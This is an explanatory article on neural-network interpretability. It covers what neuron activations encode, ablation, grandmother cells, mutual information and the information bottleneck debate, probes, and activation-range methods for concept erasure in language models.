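# What neuron activations encode, and whether single neurons specialise for output classes

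## What is a neuron's activation, and what would it mean for it to encode a class?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an answer through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers used in those steps, until its answers on example inputs are mostly right. For each input, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers who want to explain how the network works have to find out what these activations represent. For example, if a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs, cars and ships, they might ask whether it has a neuron for cats, and whether it would fail to recognise cats without that neuron.

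### From an input to class scores

A neuron (or unit) takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products, adds one more number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the nonlinearity. Image classifiers commonly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

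The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1 and a bias of −1, the total is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4. With inputs 0 and 1, the total is −2 and the activation is 0. The bias sets the threshold, so if it were lowered to −6, the activation would be 0 for both pairs of inputs.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The output layer has one neuron per class and normally no ReLU, so its values, the class scores, can be negative. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 for cat, dog, car and ship become about 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. A language model ends in the same way, but its classes are the tens of thousands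 of tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

A hidden neuron can affect the network's output only through its outgoing weights. If a neuron in the last hidden layer has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the cat score, it adds 2 to that score. A neuron in an earlier layer affects the score through the layers in between, so its effect can't be determined from a single weight.

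In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, "neuron" here means a whole feature map, which is the grid of values produced by applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) also treats each feature map as one unit, and averages over its positions when a single number per image is needed.

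### Gated neurons and negative activations

A ReLU neuron is either off, at zero, or on to some degree. Most current language models have neurons that do not work like this. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted a gated design with the name SwiGLU. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the same input and multiplies them, after passing one of them (the gate) through a smooth relative of ReLU:

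a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Here g is the gate's weighted sum and u is the other weighted sum. Swish is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. For moderately negative g, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. So with g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u = 2 and about −5.7 if u = −2. A weakly negative gate still gives a small nonzero activation, such as about −0.54 when g = −1 and u = 2.

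The sign of a neuron's activation matters because it determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output pattern. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and each neuron adds its own fixed pattern to that stream, multiplied by its activation. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron near the end of the model OLMo-7B that promotes "when" as the next word if its activation is strongly negative and suppresses "when" if its activation is positive. A search for the inputs with the highest activations would find where this neuron suppresses "when" and miss where it promotes it. Another neuron has weakly negative activations after words such as "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, and these activations reinforce "again".

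Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, and they present their readings only as possible ones. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) offers firmer evidence that negative values affect a model's predictions, because its evidence comes from an intervention. In a small set of neurons with unusually distributed outputs, the researchers replaced any negative total before the nonlinearity with zero. The models became much worse at predicting text and sharply worse on two tests of grammar. Doing the same to many more ordinary neurons left grammar largely intact. Measures designed for ReLU networks therefore need some care in language models. For instance, the selectivity index, which scores a neuron's preference for one class by dividing by a sum of its averages, can become unreliable when those averages can be negative.

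### Three things "encode" can mean

Researchers often write that a neuron "encodes" or "represents" a class, but they mean different things by it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes internal states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable format, and states the system actually uses. Applied to neurons and classes, this gives three claims: the activation correlates with the class, someone can decode the class from the activation, and the network uses the activation to reach its answer.

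Correlation is the weakest sense in which a neuron can encode a class. To test for it, a researcher runs labelled images through the network and checks whether the activation tends to differ between classes. The simplest way is to compare the neuron's average activation for each class, called the class-conditional mean. Mutual information, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about the class the activation removes, also detects dependence that averages miss. With enough images, even a tiny difference will pass the test. Suppose a neuron averages 5.1 on cats and 5.0 on everything else, and its values are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation is real, but if half the images are cats, guessing "cat or not" from the activation will be right only about 51% of the time.

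Decodability is a stricter condition, which requires that a decoder can recover the class from the activations of inputs it has not seen before. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a probe that succeeds indicates that the information is present, while a probe that fails may only have been too simple to extract it. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view, since the brain has no other visual source for it. But no linear decoder can recover that identity until later brain areas have processed the signal. Decodability therefore depends on both the activations and the type of decoder, and a linear probe's failure does not show that a more flexible probe would fail. If every probe tried fails,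 *Representation in large language models* (2025) counts that as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent.

A successful probe may have found a different feature from the one it was meant to find. The same work cites a case in which probes for the truth of statements did well on the kind of data they were trained on but poorly on negated statements, probably because they had picked up another feature that correlated with truth in the training set.

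Use is a claim about cause and effect, and no amount of decoding establishes it. Imagine a neuron that gives 8 for every cat and 0 for everything else, and whose onward weights are all zero. It correlates with the class as strongly as a neuron can, and a probe would decode "cat" from it without error. The network would give exactly the same answers if the neuron did not exist. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general point as a formal proposition: a readout can recover a property from a network's internal state although forcing that property to take different values leaves the distribution of the network's answers unchanged. (Its authors reserve the word "encoding" for the weakest of the three claims, a warning to anyone who compares papers by their vocabulary.)

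The gap also appears in trained networks that were not designed to have it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment, known as amnesic probing, in which researchers removed the information a probe had found in a language model and measured what the model could still do. The probe's performance did not reliably predict how much the model lost. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar gap in the brain. They cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised what they saw.

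A network can also need neurons that, taken alone, have no correlation with the class. Suppose two neurons each switch on for half the cats and half the dogs, but for a cat they are always both on or both off, and for a dog exactly one of them is on. A network that tells cats from dogs by comparing the two neurons needs both.

### Ablation

To show that a network uses a neuron's activation, a researcher has to interfere with the network. The basic method is ablation, which means fixing the neuron's activation at one value for every input, running the test images again, and measuring how much accuracy falls or error grows. The neuron still sends a value to the next layer, but that value no longer depends on the image. Morcos and colleagues fixed activations without changing the weights, and in convolutional networks they fixed whole feature maps. They also used cumulative ablation, in which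 they ablated a growing number of neurons and recorded accuracy as they went, to measure how much a network relies on a group of neurons.

The choice of fixed value can affect the result of an ablation. A value the neuron almost never takes could damage the network simply because it is unusual, whatever the neuron normally does. The two usual choices are zero and the neuron's mean over a data set. Morcos and colleagues compared them on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ablation to the mean did significantly more damage, even though it keeps the neuron's average contribution in place, and they used zero from then on. One comparison on one kind of network doesn't establish that the same ordering holds elsewhere, but it does show that ablation results obtained with different fixed values are not directly comparable.

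The rest of the network also responds to the damage. Hu and colleagues point to language models in which later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), to a degree that varies between inputs. They compare this with zebra finches, in which briefly silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the birds recover. A neuron can therefore show a small ablation effect even if the network was using it.

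A large effect from ablation shows that the neuron matters, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating what the neuron is supposed to do, then deriving predictions from that. For example, ablating a supposed cat neuron should reduce accuracy on cats and barely change it on cars and ships. If accuracy falls equally on all classes, "cat neuron" is the wrong description, however strongly the neuron responds to cats.

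### One cell per concept, or a pattern across many

*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea of a neuron for cats to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who proposed in 1967 that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, each responding to one complex thing such as a particular face. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, apparently unaware of Konorski, told his students at MIT a made-up story about a surgeon who removes every cell that responds to a patient's mother, some 18,000 of them, and then moves on to grandmother cells. The term has since been used mostly by people who reject the idea. The opposing view, distributed or population coding, holds that the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern of activity over many cells, each of which also responds to other things. Charles Sherrington had already described the brain in 1940 as "a million-fold democracy whose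 each unit is a cell". In 1972 Horace Barlow took a position between the two, proposing that a small number of specialised cells represent each percept. When Gross and his colleagues found cells in the monkey's temporal cortex that respond selectively to faces, many took them for grandmother cells, but even the most selective of these usually respond, more weakly, to a range of different faces.

Barwich (2019) argues in *The Value of Failure in Science* that neuroscientists lost interest in the grandmother cell rather than refuting it, partly because the idea was vague. They never settled whether the cell was supposed to respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general. A network with a fixed list of classes avoids this ambiguity. A grandmother cell for "cat" would respond to all cats and nothing else, and anyone with the network and a labelled test set can look for one.

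*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for such cells in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using groups of medical diagnoses as the concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean that a neuron is associated with only one concept, no neuron scored above 0.73, and most were not selective for any diagnosis. The paper concludes that some neurons are moderately selective but none are grandmother cells. Its measure is based on correlation, so it can't establish whether TabPFN uses the selective neurons.

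In neuroscience, too, the debate has moved away from the two extremes. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task details could still be decoded from the population after the experimenters excluded the individually selective neurons, which favours distributed coding. On the other side, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, wrote short verbal descriptions of what single neurons in a monkey's visual area V4 respond to, and generated new images from the descriptions. For 96.1% of the neurons, those images produced stronger responses than 95% of natural images do. The responses came from a computer model of each neuron, not from the monkey, but they suggest that single neurons can be much easier to describe than a strict distributed view would predict. However, a neuron can be easy to describe without being indispensable. *Grandmother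 cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues against grandmother cells on the grounds that there is no reported case of a patient who had lost the ability to recognise a single, highly familiar object.

### A toy layer

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a layer of three neurons processes images from four equally common classes, and each neuron has the same activation for every image in a given class.

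| Neuron | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Neuron A is a grandmother cell for cats, and neuron B responds to animals. Neither activation identifies a dog by itself, because A has the same value for dogs and cars, and B has the same value for dogs and cats. Together they form a minimal distributed code for dogs, since only a dog gives 0 on A and 4 on B.

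The table also shows why the two kinds of ablation can differ. Setting A to zero changes the next layer's input only for cats. Setting A to its mean of 2, a value it never takes for any image, changes that input for all four classes. How much either change would hurt performance depends on A's outgoing weights, which the table does not give. The table therefore shows what correlates with the class and what can be decoded from these neurons, but not how the network uses them.

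A is the most specialised of the three if we are looking for a class detector, because it responds to only one class. However, its activation can't be used to distinguish between the other classes, such as dogs and ships. C responds to every class, and it is the only one of the three whose activation alone is enough to identify the class of every image.

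## How much does one activation value say about the class?

Information theory measures the difference between neurons A and C of the toy layer in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Answering a yes-or-no question removes one bit of uncertainty if both answers were equally likely.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. If class y occurs with probability p(y), the entropy of the class Y is

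H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Four equally common classes have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of four. Ten equally common classes have an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The mutual information between a neuron's activation T and the class is the average drop in this uncertainty when someone learns the activation:

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) = H(T) − H(T|Y)

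H(Y|T) is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the activation is known, and H(T|Y) is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the class is known. The second form shows that a neuron can't carry more information about the class than its own entropy, though it can carry much less. A neuron that varies with the brightness of a photograph may have high entropy, but if brightness is independent of the class, the neuron's mutual information with the class is zero.

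In the toy layer, every image of a class gives the same activation, so H(T|Y) is zero and the mutual information equals H(T). If we record only whether each neuron is on or off, A is on for a quarter of the images, which gives −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾, or about 0.81 bits. B is on for half of them, which gives 1 bit. C is always on, so it gives 0 bits. If we record the full value, A and B give the same information as before, because each takes only two values, but C removes all uncertainty about the class.

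| Neuron | Information from on/off | Information from the full value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A and B together carry 1.5 bits, not 1.81, because they overlap: whenever A is on, B is on too.

By the same measure, the neuron that averages 5.1 on cats and 5.0 on everything else carries only about 0.0005 bits of information about whether an image shows a cat, out of a possible 1 bit.

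### Estimating information from counts

Activations in a trained network rarely repeat exactly, so researchers first sort them into bins (quantisation). In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) mostly used two bins per neuron, which for ReLU neurons were zero and above zero. They counted how often each bin occurred with each class in a set of labelled images and used the frequencies as probabilities.

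Suppose a noisy version of neuron A is on for 90 out of 100 cats and for 10 out of 100 images in each of the other three classes. It is on for 120 of the 400 images, so H(T) is about 0.88 bits. Within each class, 10% of the images fall in the less common bin, so H(T|Y) is about 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.41 bits, roughly half the information the noiseless neuron carries.

More bins preserve more detail, but too many inflate the estimate. If 10,000 images come from ten equally common classes and the bins are so narrow that each image gets its own, the bin always determines the class. The formula then gives the maximum of 3.32 bits, even for a neuron that outputs random numbers. Two bins and ten classes make only 20 combinations, and Amjad and colleagues had 12,000 images to spread across them when they used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

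An unrelated neuron can look slightly informative by chance. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) checked for this in *ConceptTracer* by shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation many times, to see how much information appears when there is no real connection. They applied the method to TabPFN, a network for tabular data, with medical diagnoses as labels. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, fewer than 1% of the neurons were both more informative about a particular diagnosis and more selective for it than chance would explain.

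### Neurons in later layers carry more

Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer, on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The MNIST and FashionMNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and the CIFAR-10 networks had four layers of 250 or 500 neurons. They trained each configuration from 50 random starting points, or 35 for CIFAR-10, so their results don't depend on a single network.

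Finer bins gave much the same results as two bins. But in certain FashionMNIST networks, one measure of selectivity increased from the first hidden layer to the second only with more than two bins. The results agree mainly on which neurons rank highest, and they don't rule out neurons like C, for which different levels of activation go with different classes. With two bins, a neuron can carry at most 1 bit, so no single neuron could identify a digit under this measure.

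In the MNIST and FashionMNIST networks, neurons in the second hidden layer generally carried more information about the class than neurons in the first. This held for every type of training Amjad and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, the information rose only slightly from the second to the fourth layer. Amjad and colleagues suggest that many neurons in those layers were inactive or uninformative.

This finding seems to conflict with a theorem called the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal can't add information about where it came from. If each layer computes its activations only from the previous layer, then

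I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ I(T₃;Y) ≥ …

where each T now stands for all the activations of a layer together. The inequality puts no such limit on single neurons, since a later neuron can combine information from several earlier ones.

The pair of neurons that are both on or both off for a cat, while exactly one is on for a dog, makes a good example. Call their activations a and b, let each be 0 or 1, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. Two more layers of ReLU neurons can then turn this joint pattern into a dog detector:

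| Layer | Its two neurons | Information per neuron | Information in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | p = ReLU(a − b) and q = ReLU(b − a) | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | ReLU(p + q), twice | 1 bit | 1 bit |

All the layers carry the same information, but in later layers it can be read from fewer neurons. In layer 1 it is purely synergistic, meaning neither neuron carries any of it alone. In layer 3 it is fully redundant, because the two neurons are copies of each other.

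Amjad and colleagues also use redundancy to reconcile their measurements with the theorem. If 100 neurons each carried 0.3 bits about ten classes, their total would be 30 bits. The whole layer can't carry more than 3.32 bits, so most of that total would have to be overlap. They didn't measure the overlap directly, but they could remove the 50 lowest-ranked neurons from a second layer with negligible effect on accuracy, which fits this explanation. They recommend partial information decomposition, which splits a layer's information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. The full decomposition is infeasible for a layer of this size. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, note that even nine variables would require about 5 × 10²² terms.

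### Why the exact activation contains too much

Mutual information is well defined and easy to estimate with two bins, but it can lose its meaning without them. An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations, and a real-valued activation can hold unlimited detail in its decimal places. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain the consequences for nonlinearities that always increase, such as tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out near −1 and 1. If the inputs vary continuously, the information a layer carries about its input, I(X;T), is infinite. If the set of inputs is finite, almost any choice of weights gives each input its own activation pattern, so I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input.

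If every input produces a different activation pattern, the pattern contains all the information the input has about the class, even in an untrained network. The same would be true of a single neuron's activation if we could measure it precisely enough. Training therefore can't increase this information.

Binning the activations gives a finite estimate that changes during training, but the estimate depends on the bins. Goldfeld and colleagues varied the bin size for a small network with 4,096 possible inputs. As the bins shrank, the estimate for each layer approached 12 bits, the full entropy of the input, throughout training. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) object in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that the bins are somewhat arbitrary because the network does not use them.

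### The information bottleneck dispute

That objection was part of a dispute over whether networks learn by discarding information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that a good layer should keep what it needs to predict the class and discard the rest of the input. The information bottleneck principle expresses this as a trade-off, in which a layer minimises

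I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where β sets how much prediction counts relative to compression. They trained small tanh networks on 12 binary inputs and sorted each activation into 30 bins. Early in training, the layers gained information about the class. Then came a much longer phase in which their information about the input fell. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was largely responsible for the networks' ability to avoid overfitting, that is, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. They also thought that many different sets of weights would work equally well, and concluded that interpreting a single neuron was "practically meaningless".

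Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression with tanh but did not find it with ReLU. They explained the difference using a single neuron with one input. When the neuron's weight is small, tanh is nearly a straight line, so increasing the weight spreads the activations over more bins. When the weight is very large, almost every activation is close to −1 or 1, so the activations fill only two bins and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading out as the weight grows. They also found networks that did well on new data without compressing. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the information about those inputs did fall, but this happened while the network was learning the relevant ones, not in a later phase.

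Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;T) finite by adding a little random noise to every hidden neuron. They found real compression in some of these noisy networks and traced it to clustering. During training, images of the same class move closer together in activation space until the noise makes them hard to tell apart. They argue that the binned measurements of ordinary networks had reflected the same clustering. When they trained a version of the tanh network to prevent this clustering, it showed almost no compression but reached 98% accuracy on new data, compared with 97% for the version that compressed.

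They also tested a convolutional network on MNIST. The whole-layer measurement was almost useless there because nearly every image had its own activation pattern, even with two bins per neuron. But the entropy of individual neurons in the third layer fell gradually during training. Measuring single neurons therefore detected a change that the whole-layer measurement missed, which is evidence against the view that single neurons are meaningless.

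Later work did not settle whether ReLU networks compress. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) used estimators that adapt to the activations and found compression without saturating functions like tanh. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites another study that found compression with ReLU on tasks with both relevant and irrelevant information. Westphal et al. replaced the compression term with one based on synergy between inputs and found compression with all five nonlinearities they tested, while the original measure showed it only with tanh. But the new term measures a different quantity, and they still estimate it with bins, so the result doesn't vindicate the original claim.

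Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem of continuous activations by training 375 networks in which the hidden neurons they measured could only output 0 or 1. Even then, they calculate that 10,000 images are enough for reliable information estimates only in layers of up to about ten neurons. Larger layers have so many possible patterns that the estimate levels off at log₂ of the number of images, whatever the network has learned. By this standard, many earlier measurements were unreliable.

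Within those limits, compression was common. In a large majority of their experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. But networks that compressed more did not consistently do better on new images. The theory predicts a negative rank correlation between the information a layer retained and the network's accuracy, but the correlation ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the architecture and data set. One reason they give is that a layer can lose information either by discarding irrelevant detail or by becoming useless for the task. The claim that compression explains why networks generalise has not held up well, but researchers still apply the framework, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) extends it to the training of language models.

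### Information that a simple probe can use

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby point out that, for a deterministic rule, it can't distinguish a simple relationship from an essentially random one. A linear probe is a stricter test. It scores each class by a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Restricting the probe to weighted sums is sensible because the neurons in the next layer also begin with a weighted sum.

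Usable information expresses the result in bits, as the largest reduction in uncertainty that a given type of probe can achieve. For a limited type of probe, it can be far below the mutual information. C's activation in the toy layer determines whether an image shows a dog, so it carries the full 0.81 bits about that. But the activation is 2 for dogs, between 1 for cats and 3 for cars, and a probe with one weight and one bias can only make "dog" steadily more likely or steadily less likely as the activation rises. The best such probe gains about 0.05 bits and always rates "not a dog" as more likely. A probe with a separate linear score for each of the four classes can identify all of them from the same activation, so calling a probe "linear" does not fully specify what it can extract.

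Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow from layer to layer. In the example with two neurons for cats and dogs, a linear probe on layer 1 does no better than guessing, although the layer contains the full bit of information about the class. On layer 2, the same type of probe can classify every image correctly by adding p and q.

A probe on a whole layer does not show how much each neuron contributes, so some researchers use sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons. Knauer and colleagues compared sparse probes in TabPFN with a calculation of the mutual information for each pair of neuron and diagnosis. The probes found some of the best pairs but missed the most selective ones. This is likely because a sparse probe selects neurons that predict well together, so it can omit a highly selective neuron if the others already supply the same information.

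## Do different levels of one neuron's activation mean different things?

Researchers commonly describe a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Neuron C of the toy layer gives 1 for cats, 2 for dogs, 3 for cars and 4 for ships, so they would collect only pictures of ships and call it a ship neuron. This method leaves out three quarters of the images, so they would miss that a value of 2 always means a dog.

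Bolukbasi and colleagues gave an early warning about this practice in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They found that a neuron in BERT, a language model from 2018, can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. One cause is the choice of text, because common text collections cover only a narrow slice of English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to both sports results and recipes. A search through news reports would turn up the sports results and a search through cookbooks would turn up the recipes, so each search would make the neuron look simple. The other cause is the geometry of the space in which BERT represents text. They found the same illusion for weighted combinations of neurons.

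Searching several text collections helps with the first cause, but it still examines only the highest activations.

### A description for each range of activations

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends two earlier methods, which explain only a neuron's highest activations, to its lower activations. Both methods use images in which people have outlined and labelled concepts such as objects, colours and scenes. Network Dissection marks where in the images the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations occur and picks the concept whose outlines best match the marked areas. Compositional Explanations, by Mu and Andreas, does the same with logical combinations of concepts, such as "street AND NOT car".

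La Rosa and colleagues first run all the images through the network and collect the neuron's non-zero activations at every position of its feature map. They use a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, to sort these values into five groups, and the lowest and highest value in each group become the ends of a range. For each range, they mark the image areas where the activation falls inside it. They then search for the formula of three concepts that best matches those areas, beginning with the best single concepts and extending the most promising formulas with OR, AND or AND NOT. They score each match by intersection over union:

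IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one)

If the activations in a range cover 100 positions, the formula covers 150, and 50 positions are in both, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. The older method scored every candidate formula exactly, which took more than an hour per neuron. La Rosa and colleagues first compute an optimistic estimate of each score and skip the candidates that can't have the highest score, which takes less than two minutes.

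The experiments mainly used the last layer of ResNet18, a convolutional network trained to recognise places. One neuron responded to streets in more and more specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. Lower activations often covered the area around an object that produced higher ones, so some differences between ranges may reflect only the blurred edge of a single response.

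La Rosa and colleagues then inspected the labels of 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand. About 85% were polysemantic, meaning they had unrelated labels somewhere in their range, and about 15% had related labels at every level. Mu and Andreas had found that only 31% of neurons were polysemantic when they looked at the highest activations alone. Five ranges give a neuron more chances to have an unrelated label, so the increase does not show that low activations are more mixed than high ones. If each range independently had a 31% chance of an unrelated label, 84% of neurons would have at least one. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that judging whether concepts are related is subjective.

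The lowest activations usually had no specific meaning. In the lowest range, 93% of the neurons had labels such as "black or blue or grey", which fit almost any image. The share was 37% in the second range and 1% or less in the other three. The same labels appeared in every range of untrained networks, so La Rosa and colleagues regard them as what the search returns when activations are random.

These vague labels also had the best scores, because a label that covers part of almost every image easily overlaps with any set of activations. The average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a label is meaningful. Even in the highest range, the best formula covered only 22% of the activations on average.

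La Rosa and colleagues tested whether the network uses the lower ranges by masking the activations in one range at a time and counting how many predictions changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking any of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, so the highest activations have a large effect for their number, but a description based on them alone would miss much of what influences the predictions. The test does not show that the labels are correct, because masking a range removes all the information its activations carry, whether or not the label describes it.

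### Ranges for concepts in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, start from a concept and look for its range, whereas La Rosa and colleagues start from the ranges. In their method, NeuronLens, they collect a neuron's activations for all training texts with a given label, such as sports news, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ. They then assign the concept the range

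[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where τ sets the width. They use τ = 2.5, which covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution. If a neuron averages 4 on sports news with a standard deviation of 1, its sports range runs from 1.5 to 6.5.

The formula works best if a neuron's activations for one concept follow a normal distribution, and in the models Haider and colleagues tested, they roughly do. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average skewness was close to 0 on all five data sets, and the average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was between 3.2 and 4.0. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream at the penultimate layer, not outputs of a nonlinearity. Each coordinate is a sum of contributions from many parts of the model, which may help explain why the distributions are close to normal.

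To test whether the ranges affect the model's predictions, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one concept at a time. They selected the half of neurons in BERT and GPT-2, and the 30% in Llama, with the largest average activations for the concept, ignoring sign. They set these neurons to zero, either for every text or only when the activation fell within the concept's range. Ideally, the model would fail on the target concept and do as well as before on the others. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for news articles on four topics and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

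| Model and data | Target concept, whole neuron | Target concept, range only | Other concepts, whole neuron | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

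In GPT-2 and Llama, masking only the range damaged the target concept about as much as masking the whole neuron, and did less harm to other concepts. Results were similar on a set of short texts labelled with six emotions. Masking ranges also did less damage to Llama's ability to predict ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 when Haider and colleagues masked ranges for the news topics, and to 12.8 when they masked whole neurons. But masking ranges did more harm to GPT-2's confidence on the other news topics, which fell by 22 points, compared with 16 for whole neurons.

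Masking a range changes fewer values than masking a whole neuron, so it should do less damage even if the range has no particular meaning. A comparison with equally wide ranges elsewhere in the neuron's activations would better test whether the concept's own range is special. The method is also far from isolating a concept in Llama, where erasing one news topic still lowered accuracy on the other three by 48 points.

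### Where two ranges overlap

Overlap between the ranges could explain much of this damage. Suppose the neuron that averages 4 on sports news averages 6 on business news, again with a standard deviation of 1. The business range is then 3.5 to 8.5, which overlaps the sports range between 3.5 and 6.5. If both distributions are normal, masking the sports range also masks 69% of the business activations. The ranges would separate only if the two means were at least five standard deviations apart. A narrower range with τ = 1 would mask only 16% of the business activations, but also only 68% of the sports activations.

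Haider and colleagues varied τ, which sets the width of the activation range, for GPT-2 on the news articles. The damage to the target topic stopped growing at about τ = 2.4, while accuracy on the other topics stayed above 93% until about 2.7 and fell to 88% at 4.5. The best width therefore balances damage to the target topic against accuracy on the others, and even that width can't separate distributions that overlap heavily.

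Heavy overlap is common in some models, although Haider and colleagues describe it as minimal in their abstract. In their measurements for BERT on the encyclopedia entries, 86% of the overlaps between pairs of concepts were below 25%. For Llama on the emotion texts, only 4% were below 25%, and 76% were above 50%. They acknowledge that the method can't fully separate the concepts in a polysemantic neuron.

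*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes three of the NeuronLens researchers, scored how well each neuron's activations separate all the concepts at once. The score is 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. Average scores for neurons in Gemma-2-2B, another language model, ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 across five data sets. When concepts are equally common, the square of the score is the neuron's mutual information with the concept as a share of the maximum. The average for news topics was 0.366, and a neuron with that score carries about 13% of the information needed to identify the topic. Individual neurons ranged from complete overlap to clear separation.

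Fereidouni and colleagues therefore replaced the all-or-nothing range with a probability. Let f_c(x) be how densely the activations for concept c are concentrated around the value x. If all concepts are equally common, the probability that an activation of x came from concept c is

P(c|x) = f_c(x) / Σ f_m(x)

where the sum runs over all concepts m. Within 2.5 standard deviations of the concept's mean, they multiply the activation by 1 − P(c|x). In the example with sports and business, erasing sports would leave an activation of 4 with 12% of its value, an activation of 5 with half, and an activation of 6 with 88%. Range masking would set all three to zero. Of the methods they compared, this one increased perplexity the least, and it remained competitive at removing the target concept. It can't resolve the ambiguity at 5, though, where the neuron's value fits both topics equally well and only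 other neurons could settle which one it is.

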